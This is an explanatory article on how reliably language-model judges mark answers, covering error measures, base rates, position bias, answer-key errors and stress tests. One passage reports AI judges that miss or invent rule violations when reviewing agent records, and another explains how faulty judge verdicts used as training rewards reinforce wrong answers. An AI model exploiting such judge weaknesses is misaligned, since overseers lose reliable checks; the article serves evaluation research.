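# Can AI judges be trusted to decide which answers are correct?

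## What does it mean for a machine to decide that an answer is correct?

An automated judge is a program that labels an answer correct or incorrect, or gives it a mark. Since 2023 the program has usually been a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and the answers it marks often come from other language models. Developers turned to these judges because people cannot read answers fast enough. Anyone comparing ten models on a test of 4,000 questions has 40,000 answers to mark, and another 4,000 for every new version. Developers publish the verdicts as scores, use them as rewards when training models, and use them to filter what users see.

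SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the task in a simple form. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer, the one held to be right, is "Wout Weghorst". *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced the test, lists "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" among the correct responses.

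The simplest judge accepts a response only if it is identical to the reference answer. This method, exact match, rejects the Weghorst response for its eight extra words. A looser rule would accept any response that contains the reference answer. That rule accepts the Weghorst response, but it also accepts "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst", which includes a man who did not score.

A judge can err by marking a correct answer wrong (a false rejection) or a wrong answer correct (a false acceptance). Researchers track false rejections through the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and false acceptances through its specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects).

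Much of the difficulty in judging answers comes from extra words. Two annotators checked 250 responses for *CFMatch* (2024), and just over half gave the right answer plus other correct information. One response was "Elizabeth Hartman played the role of Selina D'Arcy", while the reference answer was just "Selina D'Arcy".

### Rules, classifiers and language models

Exact match is a fixed rule, the oldest kind of checker. Fixed rules take little compute, give the same result every time, and can be read by anyone. The strictest rule-based checkers are proof assistants, which check formal mathematical proofs step by step. But whoever writes a rule has to anticipate every form a right answer can take, which is hard even in physics.

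*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which a rope holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top. The reference answer for the tension is √6P/18, where P is the weight of a ball. A model answered P/(3√6), which is the same value, as multiplying the top and bottom by √6 shows. The model still received a zero under the benchmark's rule, which scores how closely two expressions resemble each other.

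Question writers can sometimes avoid this problem through the way they design the questions. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, many of which had formulas as answers. They considered having a language model translate each formula into standard notation but decided against it because the model would introduce errors. Instead, they put specific values into the questions so that every answer consisted of numbers. Two questions still turned out to leave a convention unspecified, so the answer key (the full set of reference answers) had to allow for more than one result.

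A second kind of checker is a classifier, a small model trained to predict whether human raters would label two answers as equivalent. Jannis Bulian and colleagues collected such labels for *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) and used them to train a classifier called BEM. They counted a candidate answer as equivalent if it had at least as much relevant information as the reference answer and no more irrelevant information. Raters judged 55% of the pairs that failed exact match to be equivalent.

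The third kind is a general language model with grading instructions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post, that could not be marked by rule. They described three set-ups: the judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or grades with a reference solution. GPT-4's choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

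That figure concerns which answer people prefer, not which one is correct. The same study tested correctness on only ten maths questions, with the two answers shown in both orders, and GPT-4 did much worse, calling a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. Prompting it to reason step by step cut this to 6, and supplying a reference solution cut it to 3. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but went wrong when shown the incorrect answers. The model is long obsolete, but the gap between judging with and without a reference answer is still central to the subject.

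*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares all three kinds of checker on the same material. It uses answers that five older systems gave to trivia-style questions. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 of these answers and labelled 384 of them correct or incorrect. The table gives the average credit, on a scale from 0 to 1, that each checker wrongly gave or withheld. PEDANTS is a classifier built on the rules of quiz competitions.

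| Checker | Kind | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fixed rule | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Response contains the reference answer | Fixed rule | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| BEM | Trained classifier | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| PEDANTS | Trained classifier | 0.318 | 0.164 |
| Language model, correct or incorrect | Language-model judge | 0.027 | 0.198 |

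Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects most of the right ones. The classifiers accept too many wrong answers. The language model does best overall, which largely explains why it replaced the other methods, but it still gave correct answers about a fifth less credit than they deserved.

Many pipelines now combine fixed rules with language-model judges. *SleuthBench* (2026), a test of data analysis, checks clear numerical answers by rule, with a 5% tolerance, and uses a language model to judge the rest.

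### What goes into a judge's prompt

A language-model judge is an ordinary language model given a prompt, the text that tells it what to do. Early prompts could be very short. In *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2023), one prompt contained a question about a singer, the reference answer "Linda Davis", the candidate answer "Linda Kaye Davis", and the line "Is candidate correct?" The researchers kept only replies that began with yes or no.

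SimpleQA's prompt is much longer. It describes the task, gives sample responses for each grade with reasons, lists more detailed rules, and ends with the question, the reference answer and the response to grade. The judge returns one letter: A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted. Researchers still use this scheme. *AraDynFact* (2026) adopted the prompt for questions in Arabic, and *Cortex* (2026) uses a shorter version that defines each grade in one sentence.

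Much of the grading depends on those finer rules. When a question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, SimpleQA's prompt counts "Malia" alone as incorrect, but counts a response that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other daughter as not attempted. Numbers must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, so if the reference is 120k, 115k passes and 113k fails. A few lines later, the prompt breaks this rule by accepting 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres.

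Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, looked for responses that this prompt handles badly by running the judge ten times on each response and reading the ones where its verdicts varied most. One response gave an astronomer's rate of work as 180 stars an hour, where the reference answer was 200. They replaced the rule about significant figures with an acceptable range written into the reference answer. For the longitude of Lilongwe, anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 is now accepted. This leaves the judge less to interpret but makes its verdict depend more on whoever writes the reference answer.

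Judges differ in what they receive and what they return. The judge in *SAGE-QA* (2026) handles only responses that failed exact match. It receives the reference answers and the response, but not the question, and returns a score between 0 and 1. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) studied a university course with written proofs. Its prompt contained the problem, a marking scheme, a sample solution, the student's work and an instruction that the work need not match the sample. Other prompts contain no reference answer. In this reference-free judging, the model has to recall or derive the right answer itself.

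Wei and colleagues read 300 of their judge's verdicts, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two. They did not formally study the judge. Their result is close to the best case because they wrote each question to have a single, indisputable answer.

### Matching the key, satisfying an expert, being true

A judge's verdict of "correct" may mean that the response matches the reference answer, that a competent person would accept it, or that it is true. The three coincide for the question about Weghorst's goals, but they can differ for another question that Wei and colleagues found in their own data, which asks when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition. The car was there in both 2014 and 2015. If the reference answer is 2014 and a model responds 2015, the response is true and an expert with the records would accept it, but it does not match. A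 judge that marks it incorrect has still followed its instructions. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their questions have such defects.

What experts accept can also differ from what is true. The physicists who contributed problems to TheoPhysEval supplied their own solutions as the answer key. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes Suvrat Raju, one of the benchmark's authors, who recalled that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high 80s per cent. The team then took the apparent mistakes back to the contributors, who found subtle errors in their own calculations. With the solutions corrected, Astra had 49 of the 50 right. Its answers to the problems with faulty solutions had been correct all along, although they did not match the original key and the leading specialists would have rejected them.

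Researchers check a judge's verdict against a label they call ground truth. This label usually comes from human experts, and the physicists' case shows how literally to take the name.

In some fields no single answer is the true one, and an answer counts as correct only if experts accept it. Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, that German examination law forbids examiners from marking a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if it departs from the model solution. An AI judge that only compares answers with the model solution will reject some that the law protects. The result can also depend on which expert grades the answer. In a mock exam Nagl cites, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts, and the highest and lowest grades for the same script were on average 6.47 points apart on a scale from 0 to 18.

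For short factual questions, a match with the reference answer is good evidence that an answer is true, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is false. Feng and colleagues used answers that were already labelled correct or incorrect according to whether they agreed with a reference answer. About 30% of those labelled incorrect were factually right, whereas only about 4% of those labelled correct were factually wrong. The annotators who checked the facts sometimes disagreed (their Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but the difference between the two error rates is large enough to act on.

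On harder questions, the answer key can be the main source of error. Ansari and colleagues had physicists at Yale and elsewhere audit six physics benchmarks and trace 308 errors to their causes. The question or its reference answer was at fault in 194 cases, the checker in 95 and the model in 19. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system but had no single correct answer, because it didn't say which of two standard conventions applied and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. *HLE-Verified* (2026) classifies similar defects in another expert-written test, Humanity's Last Exam, where reference answers can be wrong, incomplete or too vague to check.

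For four of the six benchmarks in the physics audit, the reviewers looked only at questions on which every attempt by the model GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. This is a good way to find correct answers that the checker rejected, but it cannot find wrong answers that the checker accepted.

### What a wrong verdict costs

One false acceptance among 1,000 benchmark questions raises a model's score by a tenth of a percentage point, and if every model benefits equally, the ranking doesn't change. Errors do more damage when most of them push scores in the same direction. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam before the audit by Ansari and colleagues and 78.7% after it. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the reviewers cut the set from 202 questions to 116, but anyone who had read the first as a measure of the model's knowledge of physics was badly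 misled.

A judge's errors do more harm in training. The model produces many answers, the judge's verdicts serve as rewards, and training makes the rewarded kind of answer more likely. A false acceptance raises the chance that the model will give the same kind of wrong answer again, and the judge is likely to accept it again. False rejections push the model away from sound reasoning. Ansari and colleagues warn of both effects, but they did not train a model to measure them.

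In a filter, the verdict determines whether an answer reaches a person. The harm from a false acceptance depends on what that person does next, and is far greater for a drug dose than for a football result. False rejections are harder to notice because nobody sees the answers the filter holds back. Results from Feng and colleagues suggest how common they could be. They used exact-match verdicts to choose a method for turning a system's stated confidence into a decision to answer or stay silent. On 141 test answers, with a confidence threshold of 80%, the chosen method let through 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than the system's raw confidence did, and stopped only 7.8 more wrong ones. When they repeated the exercise on new questions, the chosen method's overall disadvantage was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

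## How is a judge's error rate measured?

Researchers measure a judge's error rate by having people mark some of the same answers and counting how often the verdicts differ. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Case Law* with answers about South Korean fire-safety law. They collected 876 questions that people had sent to the National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official replies. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the questions, then judged its own answers by comparing each one with the official reply and returning 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Two of the authors then marked GPT-4o's answers. The table gives each combination of verdicts as a share of the answers they marked.

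| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the humans gave the same verdict on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of the answers. Papers often report only this figure, labeled agreement, accuracy or exact match. It doesn't separate false rejections from false acceptances, and here there were 12 false rejections for every false acceptance.

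Sensitivity and specificity show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. The humans accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge also accepted most of these, 61.2% of all answers, so its sensitivity was 61.2 / 72.0, or 85%. The humans rejected the other 28.0%. The judge also rejected most of these, 27.1% of all answers, so its specificity was 27.1 / 28.0, or 97%. The judge was strict, and its verdicts would have given GPT-4o a score of 62.1%, about ten points lower than the humans gave it.

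One false rejection involved a question about whether any vehicle ramps open to the outside air are exempt from needing fire detectors. The official reply named one exemption that probably applied and advised asking the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight exemptions from the technical standard, including the right one. The judge rejected this answer, though the humans had accepted it. Chae and colleagues found that the judge tended to reject answers that were more detailed than a short official reply.

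The judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was 61.2 / 62.1, or 98.6%. Its rejections were much less reliable, since 10.8 / 37.9, or 28%, of the rejected answers were correct.

Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for luck. Imagine a judge that accepted 62.1% of the answers at random, without reading them. It and the humans would both accept 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of the answers and both reject 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6%, so they would agree on 55.3% by chance alone. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to 100% that the real judge covered:

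κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74

### The same judge with a different set of answers

Sensitivity depends only on how the judge grades correct answers, and specificity depends only on how it grades wrong ones. Precision depends on both and on the base rate, which is the share of answers that are correct.

Suppose the fire-safety judge marks 1,000 answers from a much weaker system that is right 10% of the time. It accepts 85 of the 100 correct answers and about 3.2% of the 900 wrong ones, or 29. Only 85 of the 114 accepted answers are correct, so precision has fallen from 98.6% to 75%. The judge's error rates are the same as before, but a much larger share of the answers it marks are wrong.

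The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates, holding sensitivity and specificity fixed.

| Base rate | Agreement | Precision | Share of rejected answers that are correct | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 95.6% | 75% | 2% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 96% | 13% | 0.82 |
| 72% (the real case) | 88.3% | 98.6% | 28% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 86.2% | 99.6% | 58% | 0.52 |

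Agreement is highest in the top row, even though four out of five accepted answers there are wrong. A program that rejected everything would have even higher agreement in that row, at 99%. Its kappa would be zero, meaning no better than chance. But kappa ranges from 0.33 to 0.82 for a judge whose behaviour never changes, so kappas from different sets of answers can't be compared directly.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can also change depending on which system produced the answers. A weak model's mistakes may be cruder and easier to catch than a strong model's, so it is safer to measure the judge again on each new system's answers than to reuse the old figures.

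Sample size also matters, especially for rare errors. Chae and colleagues don't state how many answers they marked. If it was 300, the 0.9% in the table represents three of the 84 wrong answers, and a 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 90% to 99%. At a base rate of 10%, precision could then be anywhere between about a half and nine-tenths. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember long tasks, used 300 answers, each labelled by at least two people, and its judge was right on 92.67% of them. That puts overall accuracy between about 89% and 95%, but the sample contains only 22 errors, counting both kinds.

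In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because it does not change with the base rate. For the fire-safety judge it is 91%. In the paper's example, two judges look for rule-breaking responses among 1,000, of which 83 break the rules. Judge A catches 63 of them and wrongly flags 133 harmless responses, while Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B has higher agreement (90% against 85%) because most responses are harmless, but A has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

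Their argument rests on using a judge to compare two models. The difference in measured scores equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the fire-safety judge the multiplier is 0.82, so a true gap of ten points would appear as about eight. The formula also makes statistical correction possible, but it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models. If it doesn't, even a judge with high agreement can rank them wrongly. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75% of them, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that was best at ranking models, compared with 68% for plain accuracy.

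Balanced accuracy suits that purpose better than it suits others. It weights sensitivity and specificity equally, which would be a strange choice for a filter on medical advice. The four counts in the two-by-two table take up little space, and readers can use them to calculate whichever measure fits their purpose.

### Twenty-one judges compared

Collot and colleagues argue that kappa is the wrong measure for judges because correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true label is known. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, instead recommend kappa as the headline figure. In March and April 2026 they ran the largest comparison of judges to date, with 21 models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. The judges chose between two answers, and the researchers checked the choices against three existing sets of labels. The labels in MT-Bench (Zheng and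 colleagues, 2023) are human preferences, while those in JudgeBench show which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench pairs a preferred response with a rejected one.

On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Expressed as a percentage, each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

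Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, which explains nearly all of it on RewardBench but not on MT-Bench. RewardBench's labels have no ties. With two equally common labels, kappa is twice the agreement minus one, so GPT-5.4's agreement of 94.0% should give 0.88, which matches their result. MT-Bench's labels are "first answer", "second answer" and "tie". If all three were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78, but they report values near 0.48. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, because they excluded pairs that humans had called a tie when calculating raw agreement and apparently included them when calculating kappa.

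The gap of 33 to 41 points is a good reason to distrust a figure like "85% agreement" when it is reported alone, because that figure leaves out every pair in which the human raters could not pick a winner. But the gap does not show that luck accounts for 33 to 41 points of the judges' agreement.

The rankings also changed from one benchmark to the next. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. This is partly because the judges were so close together on MT-Bench that tiny differences decided their order, whereas on JudgeBench kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The benchmarks also measure different things, and a model that shares people's taste in answers may be poor at telling which answer is right. GPT-4o agreed with 83% of the MT-Bench labels and 67% of the JudgeBench labels, where guessing would match about half. Gemini 3.1 Pro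 came first or second on all three benchmarks.

The judges in these results did little or no reasoning before they answered. Norman and colleagues turned off or reduced reasoning in the models that normally use it, so that all 21 would run under similar conditions. They warn that judges might score differently with reasoning on.

### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

A judge that gives different verdicts on the same answer must be wrong some of the time. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that judges' scores varied so much between runs that, in the worst case, they were almost arbitrary. Consistency depends a lot on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

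They used temperature 0 themselves and ran each pair three to five times. They measured how consistent a judge was across runs with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two sets of ratings. They also showed each pair in both orders, because an answer's quality doesn't depend on whether it comes first. The table gives results for six of the judges on JudgeBench.

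| Judge | Agreement with itself across runs (alpha) | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Agreement with the correct labels (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.98 | 37% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 22% | 0.58 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.88 | 16% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 11% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 | 2% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 2% | 0.84 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally consistent when run again, but Qwen was among the worst judges in the study and Gemini among the best. Qwen's verdicts were stable partly because it kept favouring the answer in the same position. Rerunning the two judges would therefore not have been enough on its own to show which was better.

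In this study, each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. Position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to the first answer. On MT-Bench it was 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge with low position bias can still change many verdicts when the order is swapped, because shifts toward the first answer cancel out shifts toward the second. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of 2 points on MT-Bench, but 18% of its verdicts changed with the order. The share of changed verdicts is therefore a better measure for anyone who relies on individual verdicts.

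Norman and colleagues found almost no sign on MT-Bench that judges prefer longer answers, although judges had a reputation for this too. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011. They caution that they used only one prompt and one way of measuring the effect.

A judge can increase its agreement with benchmark labels by using surface features such as length, without considering what the answers claim. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well simple predictors could reproduce benchmark labels from the surface form of the answers alone. The predictors matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. In RewardBench, always choosing the shorter response gives the right answer for 59.7% of the pairs.

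Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying a judge report kappa alongside raw agreement, show it each pair of answers in both orders, and repeat the test at least three times. They also recommend using at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness.

### Stress tests

Labelled samples show how often a judge errs on ordinary answers. In a stress test, researchers edit an answer in a known way and check whether the verdict changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND built a free tool for this, the Judge Reliability Harness. A language model rewrites each answer, a second model checks the rewrite, and a person can accept, edit or reject it.

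Several of the edits should not change the verdict. The tool adds blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, or it paraphrases the answer or changes its length without changing the content. Another edit should reverse the verdict, for instance by making an acceptable answer break the marking rules. The tool also submits unchanged answers several times.

Dev and colleagues tried the tool on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The judges marked school essays from 1 to 6 (the PERSUADE benchmark) and applied safety rules to other models' responses (FORTRESS and HarmBench). The table shows how often they gave the expected mark, averaged over the four judges.

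| Change to the answer | PERSUADE | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning reversed | not tested | 50% | 63% |
| Paraphrased | 60% | 58% | 72% |
| Lengthened | 43% | 65% | 77% |
| Layout changed (three versions) | 35–53% | 73–83% | 50–62% |
| None, submitted repeatedly | 38% | 83% | 68% |

The last row gives reason to doubt Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes of layout do more damage than changes of wording. The judges gave unchanged essays the expected mark only 38% of the time, so most of the failures after a change of layout may have nothing to do with layout. Near misses on the six-point scale also counted as failures. On FORTRESS, the judges did well with unchanged and reformatted responses, but when the meaning was reversed they were right only half the time, the same as guessing between two labels.

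All of these figures are rough, and Dev and colleagues call them preliminary. Most tests used about ten answers, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 75%.

Another test used AgentHarm, which consists of records of AI agents carrying out tasks in many steps. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, missed 5 of the 16 violations that the tool had inserted. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 2 but wrongly reported violations in 4 of 16 records that followed the rules. Human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records with inserted violations before the test, so a fully automatic version would have measured the judges against faulty labels.

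Chen and colleagues more carefully compared edits that should change a judge's verdict with edits that should not. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed. Human annotators, not a model, decided which edits changed the correct verdict. When set to be stable, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not change it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should. They were better at detecting when a claim had been widened, say from one river basin to all basins, than when it had been strengthened, say from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves".

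This is a subtle task, and a judge with a reference answer may do much better at spotting a wrong name or number. The method applies to any judge, though, and it detects a fault that stability tests cannot, since a program that accepts every answer is perfectly stable.

### When the experts disagree

The human labels, which this section has so far treated as correct, can be uncertain, as one of the false acceptances in the fire-safety study shows. Someone asked when a military building is due for its first inspection if there is no record of when it was approved for use. The official reply was to ask the Ministry of National Defense for the date, while GPT-4o advised checking the regulations or asking the fire authorities. The judge accepted GPT-4o's answer and the humans rejected it, but Chae and colleagues describe the advice as functionally equivalent to the official reply. If that is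 right, the error was in the human label. The study's two markers agreed well (a kappa of 0.88), but not on every answer.

A judge's kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how well humans agree with each other on the same task. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, the judge's kappa for one kind of label was 0.52, which looks poor by itself but is close to the 0.54 that two human experts reached with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) studied an easier task, comparing 1,994 answers with reference answers. Human experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80 on that task, so a judge with 0.52 would have been far below the human standard. Of the 54 judges tested, 27 came close to 0.80 or slightly exceeded it.

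A judge's agreement with people has to be measured in the same way as people's agreement with each other. Researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, and measure the judge against that. The median smooths out individual quirks, so almost anyone will agree with it better than with a single person. Comparing the judge's score with how well individual people agree with each other therefore gives the judge an unfair advantage.

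*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured this advantage in three studies of software engineering. In one, six people rated how well 400 commit messages, programmers' short notes describing a change to their code, explained the reason for the change. On the half of the messages that divided the raters most, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63 (again by Krippendorff's alpha) and the raters' agreement with each other was 0.40, which made GPT-4 look like the better rater. The researchers then scored each person the same way as GPT-4, by comparing their ratings with the median of the other five. The humans now scored 0.57, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

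Selecting disputed items can also make an AI judge look better than human raters when it isn't. Another of the studies had three human ratings for each summary of a piece of code. On the most disputed summaries, the human raters' agreement was close to zero, necessarily, because those summaries were selected for the raters' disagreement. GPT-4-turbo scored 0.41 to 0.45. But when He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to select the disputed summaries, the human had a lead of about the same size.

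Across all the items, the judges from the original studies scored below the human standard, although for code readability the difference could have been due to chance. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently score better. Disagreement among people doesn't explain the low scores, because the three newer models reached only 0.52 to 0.68 even on summaries where all three people had given the same mark for content.

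He and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's score next to the score of a person tested the same way, separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't. When a single number is needed, they propose a scale on which 0 means marking at random and 1 means agreeing with a human as well as another human does. The scale gives more weight to items on which people agree.

Some recent papers report enough to fairly compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked three kinds of verdict. For one kind, kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, and the judge reached 0.77 against their combined label. Across all three kinds, the judge's kappa with individual experts was between 0.66 and 0.88, so its good result does not depend on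 combining the experts' labels.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) also compares individuals, but on only ten pairs of AI-written research reports, each judged by five people. The judge agreed with a given person 68% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 58% of the time. The confidence interval for the judge runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may be no better than a typical person. Because the experts often disagreed with each other, there may also be little shared standard for the judge to meet.

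Better statistics can't help if the rating form doesn't let people record what they think. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) consider raters who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable but have to tick one. If such raters tend to tick "yes" and the judge tends to return "no", the results show a disagreement that doesn't exist. They recommend letting raters tick every verdict they consider reasonable. In an experiment with five commercial models that rated online comments for toxicity, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by theirs. The effect should be smaller for factual questions, which are much less a matter of opinion than toxicity. It could be large in law, where several answers may be defensible.

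## How accurate is a judge that has the answer key?

A judge's easiest task is to decide whether a response gives the same number as the reference answer, and current models almost never get this wrong. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested AI systems on maths questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 received a two-sentence prompt containing the response and the reference answer, and had to reply only "Correct" or "Incorrect" depending on whether they matched.

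Park and colleagues checked the judge on the 227 questions whose answers are whole numbers. A program can compare two whole numbers perfectly, but it first has to find the final answer in a response that may be very long. Fixed rules found a final answer in 70,431 of the 95,072 responses. On those, the rules and the judge agreed 99.31% of the time. The judge accepted 351 answers that the rules rejected and rejected 132 that the rules accepted.

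The rules were probably wrong in most of these 483 disagreements. When a response consisted only of the answer, or put it in a marked box, the rules and the judge disagreed on just 20 of 44,982 responses. The other 463 disagreements came from responses where finding the answer took guesswork, such as taking a number from the last line. In these cases, the rules typically took an intermediate result from a long calculation. This would also explain why the judge looks slightly lenient, since a rule that takes the wrong number from a correct response will reject it.

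The check doesn't cover the other 112 questions, most of which have fractions, decimals or algebraic expressions as answers. These questions most needed a judge, because the same answer can be written in many ways.

In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, a judge wrongly rejected a formula from GPT-5.6 Sol. The question asks for the force between the ends of a polymer when the distance x between them is small. The reference answer is 3E(0)x/(nℓ)², where E(0) is the polymer's kinetic energy at zero extension, n is the number of mass points in the chain and ℓ is the spacing between them. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a more general formula and then its simpler form for very small x, which matches the reference except for a minus sign showing that the force is attractive.

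This question comes from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which uses a language-model judge. After the reviewers set aside faulty questions, 4 of the 12 remaining rejections were wrong. On the two benchmarks in the audit that used only fixed rules, 88 of the 91 remaining rejections were wrong. A language-model judge with a correct answer key still makes mistakes on formulas, but far fewer than fixed rules do.

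### Vague and partly correct answers

Two years earlier, *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found that judges made mistakes even on trivia. The study had eleven language models mark answers to 400 trivia questions using reference answers. It used trivia because people rarely disagree about it. On average, the study's human markers matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. The best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two large Llama models, reached about 0.88 on Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa, compared with 0.96 for people. The scores they gave were up to 5 points off. Some of the weaker judges rejected answers copied word for word from the key, or accepted "Yes" and "Sure" as answers to any question.

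Thakur and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. The table shows how many of each type were rejected by two of the best judges. The two middle rows are based on few answers.

| Fault in the answer | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong person or thing | 98% | 97% |
| Names too many | 90% | 90% |
| Names too few | 80% | 60% |
| Too vague | 34% | 23% |

Their example of a vague answer is "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", given in response to a question about the five Tudor monarchs. They counted it as wrong because it doesn't specify Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I. Many quizmasters would accept it, so the low figures in the last row partly reflect a strict marking rule that the judges did not apply.

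A judge can misgrade many answers and still rank systems correctly. In the same study, the rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer ranked the nine systems almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But these systems ranged from small Llama 2 models to GPT-4 Turbo, which makes them much easier to rank than today's leading models.

All of those judges are now obsolete. GPT-5 was so accurate on whole numbers that it could have rejected very few exact copies of the key, and Feng and colleagues' 2026 judge gave almost no credit to wrong answers on trivia. Vague answers are still a problem, though. When Feng and colleagues ran four of their earlier judges twice on the same answers, the verdicts that changed most were "cannot judge" and in-between labels such as "partial". Between 79% and 89% of the answers labelled "cannot judge" were correct.

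Students' answers are harder to mark than trivia because they are often partly right. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on short answers to science questions that people had already labelled. The judge had the question, a reference answer and the marking guidelines. With two labels, correct and incorrect, it matched the human label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. With five labels (correct, partly correct, contradictory, irrelevant and off-topic), it matched only 57% of the time, and kappa fell to 0.34. It most often confused correct answers with partly correct ones, in both directions. It also often gave irrelevant answers partial credit.

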